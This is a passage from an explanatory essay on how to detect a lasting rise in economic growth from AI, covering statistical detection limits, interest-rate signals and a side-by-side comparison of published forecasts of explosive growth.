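- the rise is sudden and permanent, and the observer knows when it began

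It is also generous because, after n years, bad luck will have kept the measured average below the two-standard-error line about half the time. The next table shows how long an observer has to wait for an 80% chance that the average has crossed the line, and how long the wait is for the original 50% chance if the observer has to estimate the old mean from 20 earlier years.

| Rise in growth | Years, by the formula | Years for an 80% chance | Years if 20 earlier years supply the mean |
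|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 36 | 73 | Never |
| 1 point | 9 | 18 | 16 |
| 2 points | 2.3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 points | 1 | 2 | 1.1 |

Good and bad years also tend to come in runs. If the correlation between one year's growth and the next is 0.3, the nine years become about 17. Revisions matter less, because adding independent errors of the size that BEA makes in annual figures would lengthen the nine years to only about ten.

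Quarterly figures arrive sooner than annual ones but vary more. The standard deviation of annualised US quarterly growth was 5.2 percentage points in 1999–2022, a period that includes the pandemic. If quarters were independent, it would take twelve of them, or three years, to distinguish a rise of 3 percentage points from ordinary variation.

Ordinary variation in growth is almost irrelevant to a 30% threshold. The formula matters for a low threshold such as 6%, and for detecting a gradual acceleration in its early years.

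### Why recent breaks are the hardest to find

Economists call a lasting change in a series a structural break. To test for a break at a particular date, they can fit one average to all the data, then fit separate averages before and after that date, and check whether the separate averages fit better by more than chance would explain.

Usually nobody knows in advance when growth will change, so the standard method is to test every possible date and keep the one with the strongest evidence for a break. The best of many dates will look convincing even in random data, so the test has to be stricter. For a single change in average growth, it requires a difference of about three standard errors instead of two. If the earlier average is known, that would lengthen the time needed to detect a 1-point rise from nine years to about 20.

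The test also works badly near the end of the data. Suppose growth rose by 1 point at some time in the past 60 years, again with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the rise came halfway through, there are 30 years on each side and the difference is about 2.6 standard errors. If it came three years ago, the difference is only 1.1 standard errors, because a three-year average is imprecise. For this reason, analysts commonly exclude the first and last 15% of dates when they look for a break. With 60 years of data, the test then cannot detect a break in the last nine years, which are the ones that matter for AI.

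A more useful approach is to forecast recent data on the assumption that there was no break, then check whether the actual data fall outside the forecast range. This can give an early warning, but repeating it often will produce false alarms. Even if average growth never changes, growth in any single year has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the mean by more than two standard deviations. The chance of this happening at least once in ten independent years is 21%.

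### The American productivity boom of the 1990s

The last large acceleration in US productivity growth took years to be widely recognised. Growth in output per hour rose around 1995 from about 1.5% a year to about 3%. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was arguing by 1996 that official figures were missing a productivity gain, but many economists remained doubtful until about 1999 or 2000. Evidence from individual industries, especially those that made or used computers, helped persuade them.

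The formula gives a similar date. A rise of 1.5 points takes four years to stand out, so an observer who knew the starting year could have expected to see it by 1999. The rise was less visible in total output. On Jones's figures, growth in output per person rose by only 0.73 points, which would take 17 years to stand out.

Revisions moved the figures in both directions. In 1999 BEA began to count software as investment, which raised measured growth. In 2001 it cut its estimate of growth in 2000 from 5.0% to 4.1%. The revised figures still showed a boom, but with a much weaker final year.

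The productivity boom of the 1990s ended around 2004, long before 17 years had passed. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, finds that TFP growth rose after 1990 until the mid-2000s and then declined. Its average over 1990–2012 was slightly lower than in earlier decades. An economist who identified the boom in 2000 and expected it to last would have been proved wrong within about five years.

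Booms in other countries often end early too. In *Takeoffs*, Aizenman and Spiegel (2007) studied countries that emerged from stagnation and whose output per person then grew by more than 3% a year for at least five years. Only 46% of these 131 takeoffs lasted eight years or more, the minimum that Hausmann and colleagues use for an acceleration. Some were still under way when the data ended, so the true share may be higher. Most of the countries were much poorer than the United States, and takeoffs were less likely to last where commodities made up more of output. The figure is only a rough guide to how long an AI-driven boom might last, but it is a reason not to treat five years of fast growth as proof of a permanent change.

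### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

A lasting rise in growth is slow to show up in total output, so the economist William Nordhaus looked for other signs. He uses "singularity" for the point after which improvements in computing make growth accelerate sharply, and he dates it to when growth passes 20% a year, the bottom of Cotra's range.

His argument depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If computers can easily replace workers, firms use more and more computers, which improve quickly and make up a growing share of production. If they can't, the tasks that need workers limit growth, however cheap computing becomes. In one simulation, where computers improve by 10% a year and substitute fairly easily for labour, growth remains moderate for decades and then goes "off the charts" after about 70 years.

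He derived seven tests from this model, one about what people buy and six about how firms produce it. The table compares his results with a later set of indicators from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), last updated on 1 July.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's US data | His result | Stanford indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending moves towards industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | Not met | Not included |
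| Productivity growth rises | No acceleration up to 2014 | Not met | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Met | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods fall in price faster, relative to wages | Fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Not met | Not included |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Grew slightly more slowly | Not met | Left out |
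| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software's share rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Met | Mild to strong evidence |
| Wage growth rises | Slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Not met | Not included |

Even the two tests that were met pointed to a distant date. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. He extended the trend since 2000 in a straight line and found that capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach the corresponding level. But the process is supposed to accelerate, so a straight line is a poor way to date it. The tests are good evidence that no acceleration had begun by about 2014, but much weaker evidence of how far away one was.

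The published version of Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021) has six tests, including how easily capital can replace labour and how much productivity growth the national accounts miss. The Stanford researchers leave out both because regular, reliable estimates are hard to obtain. They also drop the ratio of capital to output because they disagree with Nordhaus about which way it would move. He expects it to rise, whereas they argue that in a highly automated economy each unit of capital would eventually produce more, so the ratio would fall.

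Further measures, such as interest rates and energy use, bring the total to 12. One of the more informative of these is the share of each dollar spent on a product that eventually goes to the owners of capital, counting every supplier along the way. If this share reached 100% for electronics, machines would be making electronics without paid human work at any stage, much as robots make robots in Trammell's example. The share for electronics has been flat or slightly falling.

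To classify an indicator, the researchers usually fit a trend to data from 1997 to 2019, then simulate thousands of possible later paths around the trend's 2010 level. Recent data above 80% of the simulations count as mild evidence of transformation, and data above 95% count as strong evidence. In July 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The neutral ones included growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity.

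The six positive results out of 12 are weaker evidence than they seem, even though chance alone would produce only two or three. Several indicators overlap, and the method deliberately counts the continuation of an old upward trend as evidence. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, had been rising for years. They show that the economy is moving in the expected direction, but not that AI has made it move faster. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab likewise sees "no decisive evidence" of transformation so far.

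### Real interest rates

Financial markets could react years before output does. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates would already be high. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, and people who expect to die have little reason either. Both would lend only at a higher rate. In the simplest version of the theory,

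real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of catastrophe + γ × growth in consumption per person

where γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people become richer. With impatience of 1%, no risk and γ equal to 1, growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%. Expected growth of 30% would give 31%, and a 5% yearly risk of catastrophe would raise the original 3% to 8%.

Because rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when they wrote, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, also compares countries and finds that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out to be faster, as Andrews and Farboodi (2025) report in *Pricing Transformative AI*.

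Interest rates rise less when much faster growth is only possible than when it is certain. Andrews and Farboodi show that "bliss", meaning growth so fast that nobody needs more money, has the same effect on a safe bond as "doom", because the bond's payout is worthless to the holder in both cases. If p is the chance of either one before a bond matures in h years, the bond's yield rises by about −ln(1 − p) / h, all else equal.

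| Chance of doom or bliss before the bond matures | Extra yield on a 10-year bond | Extra yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Low rates are thus good evidence that investors don't think such an outcome is nearly certain, but investors could still give it a 10% chance. An extra 0.4 percentage points on a 30-year bond's interest rate would be hard to distinguish from the effects of government borrowing or central bank policy.

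To isolate the effect of AI news, Andrews and Farboodi looked at US government bond yields around 15 releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In their model, this means investors expected less growth, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points. The releases may have disappointed investors who had expected more. But yields began to fall before the releases, and with so few events, other economic news could have affected the result.

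There are also objections to the theory. Greater uncertainty about growth can lower interest rates because people save more to protect themselves, although Andrews and Farboodi don't think this explains their results. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led to new goods, such as treatments that prolong healthy life, a dollar might be more useful in the future than today, even to someone much richer. People might then save more, which would push interest rates down.

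Interest rates could also rise because people want to own AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models an economy where a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. Competition for wealth raises one-year interest rates from about 3% to 10–16% in the main scenarios. A rise in rates would therefore not show whether investors expected abundance, catastrophe or competition to own AI.

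The signal from real interest rates is currently weak. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated the real rate on 10-year US government bonds as neutral in its June 2026 edition and as mild evidence in July. In both months it described rates as elevated but not clearly outside their historical range.

### False alarms and misses

Any rule for recognising faster growth trades false alarms against misses. Suppose annual growth averages 3%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and is independent from year to year. The table shows how three rules perform each time someone applies them, before and after a rise.

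| Rule | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a rise to 4% | Chance of detecting a rise to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year above 5% | 9% | 25% | 75% |
| One year above 6% | 2% | 9% | 50% |
| Three-year average above 5% | 1% | 12% | 88% |

The three-year rule is the best of these at detecting a large rise in growth, but it takes three years, and all the rules usually miss a small rise.

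An investment boom can cause a false alarm that lasts for several years, because the investment itself raises measured growth whether or not it pays off. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest roughly double that in 2026. They infer that a boom large enough to justify such investment would raise productivity in the AI sector about 2.7-fold. Investors must expect a boom of that size for the spending to make sense, but they could be mistaken. Even if they are right, a sector that produces 1% of GDP would add less than 2% to total output by becoming 2.7 times as productive.

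Productivity can also rise because employers cut hours. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points out that annual growth in US labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–2019, while output kept growing at about its earlier pace. New technology could explain this, but so could firms shedding surplus workers they had kept through the pandemic. If a firm with 100 workers making 100 units finds it can make the same 100 units with 95 workers, output per worker rises by about 5% without any new technology.

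A revision to employment can have the same effect on paper. In February 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of US job gains in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson saw this as evidence that AI's productivity gains were finally visible, while the economist Torsten Slok still saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation. In a workforce of about 160 million, 403,000 fewer jobs would raise growth in output per worker by only about a quarter of a percentage point. Under the formula's assumptions, a rise of that size would take 144 years to detect, so the revision alone is very weak evidence of a lasting rise in growth.

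A lasting rise in growth can be missed if firms are reorganising in ways that lower measured productivity at first, as in the productivity J-curve, or if people are spending more on new goods whose output grows slowly. In both cases, figures for individual industries may show the change before total output does.

### An order for consulting the indicators

The earliest indicators are also the easiest to misread, so it makes sense to use them to decide what to examine next:

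1. Start with AI investment and long-term real interest rates, which reflect expectations. A rise in both would justify a closer look, though low rates would not be a reason to stop.
2. Check whether machines are replacing labour throughout supply chains, and whether electricity generation is rising faster than usual.
3. Look for higher productivity and falling prices in industries that use AI. This would help distinguish a lasting change from a construction boom.
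4. Compare national output with its earlier peak to exclude a rebound, and check that growth has risen as well as output per hour. Use annual figures where possible.
5. Confirm the rise in world output over three or four years for a high threshold and longer for a low one, using revised figures.

Someone deciding whether to prepare for faster growth should act well before the fifth step, whereas someone settling a bet should wait for it.

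## Comparing forecasts that use growth thresholds

Forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth range from almost no change to infinite output within six years. The range is so wide partly because the forecasts predict different things. Some concern the world and others the United States. Some assume that very capable AI arrives, while others allow for the chance that it doesn't. A growth figure can also be for a single year or an average over as many as twenty years.

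### Forecasts made before 2025

Cotra's 2020 report forecasts when developers could afford to train a transformative model, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and growing budgets. Her median date was about 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she brought it forward to about 2040.

Part of that change came from her using a less demanding threshold for transformative AI. In 2020 she imagined AI that could do almost everything a remote worker does. By 2022 she thought it would be enough for AI to automate most of the work of AI research, because progress would then become many times faster. The difference between the two dates therefore overstates how much her view of the pace of progress changed.

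David Roodman, then an adviser at Open Philanthropy, left AI out of his model. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he fitted a curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE, with growth speeding up as the economy gets larger. A curve like this reaches infinity at a definite date. Suppose one doubling of output takes 20 years and each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before. The doublings take 20, 14, 9.8 years and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 20 / (1 − 0.7), or about 67 years. On Roodman's median path, output becomes infinite in 2047. He took this as a sign that the model leaves something out, such as natural resources.

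Kokotajlo used Roodman's model to estimate a date for transformative AI in *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* (2020). He started from Cotra's statement that world output would more than double within four years of such AI. Measuring Roodman's graph with a ruler, he found that output on the median path doubles between about 2037 and 2040, which puts transformative AI at about 2037. He advised against using this date as a forecast because the method ignores everything people know about AI. The method also assumes that the long acceleration in growth, which stopped in the 1970s, will resume.

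In his 2021 report, Davidson asks whether AI could restart the acceleration of economic growth. For most of history, new ideas supported more people, who had more ideas. AI could create a similar loop, in which ideas lead to more AI systems, which produce more ideas. According to *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023), Davidson gave more than a 30% chance that human-level AI would arrive in time for growth to reach 30% by 2100. If it did, he gave at least a one-in-three chance that growth would reach that rate, so his overall probability of 30% growth by 2100 was more than 10%.

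Erdil and Besiroglu were more confident. They put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if developers build AI that can broadly substitute for human labour, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Someone who gives such AI a 60% chance of arriving in time would therefore put the overall probability at about 30%.

Their main argument concerns returns to scale. An economy with twice as many factories and workers can make twice as much with the same technology. It also has twice as many people looking for better technology, so its output should more than double. Investment can't add people, but it can add AI workers. Suppose output is proportional to K^1.2, where K is everything the economy can build, AI workers included, and the economy invests a fixed share of its output. If K starts at 1 and grows at a rate of 10% a year,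 then

growth rate of K = 10% × K^0.2

The growth rate starts at 10%, reaches 30% after 33 years and becomes infinite after 50. If the exponent on output were 1 instead of 1.2, the rate would stay at 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could become explosive without increasing returns if AI workers are cheap enough.

They weigh this against regulation, physical bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what its developers intend. They also discuss evidence that a country's institutions strongly influence its growth, which gives reason to doubt that adding workers would be enough. They consider most of the objections unlikely to be decisive, but strong enough that high confidence in explosive growth isn't justified.

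### What economists expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished it. They reweighted the economists' answers to match the experience and location of the people they had invited, which changed the results little.

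Respondents gave forecasts of US growth based on everything they believed, then repeated them for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

- **Slow:** AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
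- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, shortens years of research to months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

An ability counts only if AI can use it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios don't specify how widely firms would use AI. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%.

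These are the median forecasts of average yearly growth over two five-year periods.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' median growth forecast for the rapid scenario is below the US average from 1951 to 1973, which was about 4.1% a year. Economists mostly explained this by saying that AI would be adopted slowly, as electricity and cars were. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some doubted that any rich country could sustain growth above 10%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey. The respondents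 with the highest growth forecasts tended to expect scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh these obstacles.

The median forecasts are highly uncertain. For 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80% range is 1.0% to 7.0%, and the median AI expert's is 2.3% to 9.3%.

The survey would also miss a boom between its two forecast periods. If growth reached 30% in 2035 and had returned to 3% by 2045, a forecaster who predicted this would still answer 3% for 2045–2049. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have relied too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. In February 2026, a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

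### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they expect AI to improve at different speeds. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 (a measure of how widely possible outcomes are spread) into four parts.

| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
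| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about AI's economic effects. The result for 2045–2049 is similar, at 19.4% and 0.3%.

This finding holds for these economists, but it depends on their belief that even rapid progress would add little to growth. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 7% chance and another gives it 20%. Their overall growth forecasts would differ by only 0.13 percentage points if both thought the scenario would add 1 point to growth, but by more than 3 points if both thought it would add 25. Disagreement about when very capable AI will arrive would therefore matter far more among people who expect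 it to cause explosive growth.

The method has two smaller weaknesses. Respondents could imagine different AI abilities within the same scenario, and many assumed faster progress in cognitive work than in robotics. The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which is more likely counts as disagreement about economic effects. But the economists' median growth forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 percentage points, so separating them would probably reclassify about 2% of the total variance.

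### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios for 2030

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic's research institute published a much faster scenario. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model the US economy up to the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions, and they attach no probabilities to them. (Jones is Charles Jones again.)

| | Mid-2026 | Modest change | Substantial change | Extreme change |
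|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity on those tasks, compared with no AI | 1.35- to 1.57-fold | 1.35-fold | 1.57-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Growth in the year to January 2030 | | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP in January 2030, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

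The speed of adoption drives the result in the extreme scenario, where the share of tasks done with AI rises about 21-fold in three and a half years. The scenario also assumes that AI does 90% of this work without a person and that no new tasks appear for people to do. If the supply of capital responds more weakly to higher returns, the scenario's GDP gain falls from 32% to 21%.

Even the extreme scenario doesn't reach the higher thresholds. Korinek and colleagues measure growth as a change in logarithms, so their 15.4% equals an ordinary percentage increase of 16.6%. GDP rises by 40% between mid-2026 and January 2030, far short of doubling. But growth is still accelerating when the scenario ends, and the model leaves out robots that could take over physical work. So the scenario doesn't show whether growth would later pass 30%.

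Korinek and colleagues also asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median growth rate in the year to January 2030 was 5.3%, and the middle half of the results ran from 3% to 10%. When Karger and colleagues asked the public about growth directly, the forecast for 2025–2029 was only 2.4%. The samples and periods differ, but many people may hold beliefs about AI that imply faster growth than they would predict themselves, or the model may overestimate how much AI use raises output.

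### RAND's comparison of tools and agents

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares two extreme futures for an advanced economy like the United States. In "Tool World", AI only makes people more productive. In "Agent World", AI systems can do any job, including research, and firms can make more of them by buying computing power.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different assumptions. Between 2025 and 2045, growth averages 1.8% a year without AI, 2.0% in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World. The median for Agent World is lower, at 4.6%, because a few runs with extremely fast growth pull up the average. These runs raise average GDP even more. Agent World's GDP in 2045 is on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, but it would be only about 1.7 times as large at the median growth rate.

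The results depend most on how many AI workers the model assumes a given amount of computing can run. Sytsma has no direct evidence for this number and varies it by a factor of 1,000. The share of GDP that goes into computing also matters. Agent World does better in 98% of the runs, but this is weak evidence that AI agents will speed up growth, because the model treats AI workers as perfect substitutes for people and leaves out the costs of adoption. Sytsma also assumes that developers have made the agents safe, and presents the result as an upper bound on the economic benefits.

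A twenty-year average can also obscure a short period of rapid growth. At an average of 5.8% a year, an economy grows about 3.1-fold in twenty years. It could do this by growing at 2% for sixteen years and 22% for four, which would meet the four-year doubling threshold, or by growing at 5.8% every year, which would meet neither that threshold nor the 30% one. In Agent World, growth tends to speed up late. Where AI makes up more than 90% of researchers, growth by 2045 is at least 15 percentage points faster than in Tool World.

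### Models in which growth feeds on itself

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates a feedback loop across the whole economy. Investment buys computing power and funds better chips and software. These let AI automate more tasks, which raises output and funds more investment. Users choose their own assumptions on a website, including how easily AI can replace human labor and how much computation full automation requires, so GATE has no single forecast or probability.

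In GATE, an imaginary planner makes investment decisions to maximise the long-run consumption of a typical household. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance what AI will be able to do. Real investors don't know this, and they can't capture all the benefits of the research they pay for. Both differences would probably slow investment, and Epoch AI offers optional settings for them. But GATE also leaves out productivity growth unrelated to AI, which makes its growth rates slightly too low.

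Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study two feedback loops: a technological loop, in which progress in one field of research speeds up others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Ideas also become harder to find, which makes both loops weaker. Growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome this effect.

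The feedback loops have to be combined because together they can speed up progress even when one alone would not. Suppose each doubling of technology makes the next one require three times as much research. If better AI doubles the amount of research each time, the next doubling takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows. If higher output also pays for twice as many AI researchers, the amount of research quadruples and the next doubling takes only three quarters as long. If the first doubling took two years and this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would occur within eight years.

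In a simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues find that growth becomes infinite within six years if AI automates all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors. They find that bottlenecks don't change this if automation advances quickly enough. The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated, so it isn't a forecast counted from today.

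The strength of the loops remains uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves measuring its own version of the condition, which includes economic feedback, to future work. The standard models also assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* disputes this, arguing that extra researchers help only if they can do useful parts of the work at the same time. A billion AI researchers might still have to wait for the result of one experiment. Even so, the essay's author thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion.

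Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives separate probabilities that three feedback loops could keep AI progress accelerating: about 50% for better software alone, about 65% for better chip technology, and 80% for producing more chips. These probabilities are for accelerating AI progress, not explosive GDP growth.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Whose output | Condition | What the figure measures | Result | Main assumption |
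|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 and 2022 | World | None on the date; growth assumes AI is in use wherever profitable | Date when AI could cause growth of 20–30% | Median of 2050, later 2040 | Computation needed for training |
| Roodman, 2020 | World | None | Date of infinite output | Median of 2047 | Past acceleration resumes |
| Kokotajlo's conversion, 2020 | World | None | Start of a doubling within four years | About 2037 | Same as Roodman |
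| Davidson, 2021 | World | None | Peak year above 30% by 2100 | More than 10% | AI restores the loop between ideas and researchers |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023 | World | AI can broadly replace human labour | Peak year above 30% by 2100 | About 50% | Investment can add workers |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | US | None | Average for 2045–2049 | 2.5% | Slow adoption |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | US | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Average for 2045–2049 | 3.5% | Slow adoption |
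| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | US | AI used for 30% of tasks by 2030 | Single year to January 2030 | 15.4% | Very fast adoption |
| Sytsma, Agent World | US and similar economies | Safe AI that can replace any worker | Average for 2025–2045 | 5.8% | AI workers per unit of computing |
| GATE | World | Chosen by the user | Growth in each year | No single figure | Well-informed, optimal investment |
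| Davidson and colleagues, 2026 | A model economy | All software research and 5% of other work automated | Time until growth is infinite | Within six years | Strength of the feedback loops |

### Differences that come from definitions

Davidson's 10% chance of explosive growth accounts for the possibility that the necessary AI never arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of about 50% is conditional on its arrival. Under that condition, Davidson puts the chance at one in three or more, so the two forecasts differ only slightly and may not differ at all.

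Much of the gap between the Anthropic Institute's scenarios and the survey comes from averaging. Over the five years from January 2025, growth averages about 2.3% in the modest scenario, 3.7% in the substantial one and 7.9% in the extreme one. The substantial scenario's average is the same as AI experts and superforecasters expect for 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid, although its growth reaches 5.4% in the last year. The extreme scenario's average is still well above the economists' 90th percentile of 5.5%.

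Converting US growth to world growth also makes a large difference. If the US economy grew by 16.6% and the rest of the world by 3%, world output would grow by about 6.5% at market exchange rates, so the Anthropic Institute's most dramatic scenario would barely pass a 6% threshold for world growth.

Other forecasts conflict because they date different events. Roodman's 2047 and Kokotajlo's 2037 are dates for different events on the same curve. Cotra's 2040 is compatible with the Metaculus median of 2059 for growth above 30%, because she was forecasting when the technology would arrive and the Metaculus forecasters were predicting when it would have that effect on growth. Pessimists and optimists may also be describing different kinds of AI. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth. He was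 assessing the tasks that firms could realistically give to AI in the near term, whereas models of explosive growth usually assume that machines can do nearly everything.

### Disagreements that remain

The deepest disagreement is about what would happen if AI could do most human work. Suppose the US economy grew by 30% in one year between 2045 and 2049 and by 3% in each of the other four. Growth would average 7.9% a year over the five years. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 90th percentile for this average is 7.0%, so a typical economist gives even one such year less than a 10% chance. Erdil and Besiroglu's 50% estimate applies to the whole century and to somewhat more capable AI, which explains part of the gap. But the economists' written reasons suggest that most expect no growth explosion at any date. They think power stations, laws and habits would keep limiting growth,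 while Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that most such obstacles would be enough to prevent an explosion.

Another real dispute is over how much automating research would speed up growth. Davidson and colleagues find that it can make growth infinite within six years, while in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario faster research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030. Korinek is an author of both papers, so the difference comes from the models. In the Anthropic Institute's model, physical tasks still slow research, and some of the feedback between research and automation is left out. Korinek and colleagues therefore say their estimate of the effect is probably a lower bound. Measuring how much faster research goes when AI does more of it would help settle the dispute.

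The speed of adoption may become clear sooner. The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios hardly differ before the end of 2027. By mid-2028, on the S-shaped paths that Korinek and colleagues assume, people would be using AI for about 3% of all tasks in the modest scenario, 5% in the substantial one and 12% in the extreme one. If the share were close to 3%, growth of 15% by 2030 would be very unlikely. If it were 12%, adoption would be as fast as the extreme scenario requires, but economists could still doubt that it would raise output as much as the model predicts.
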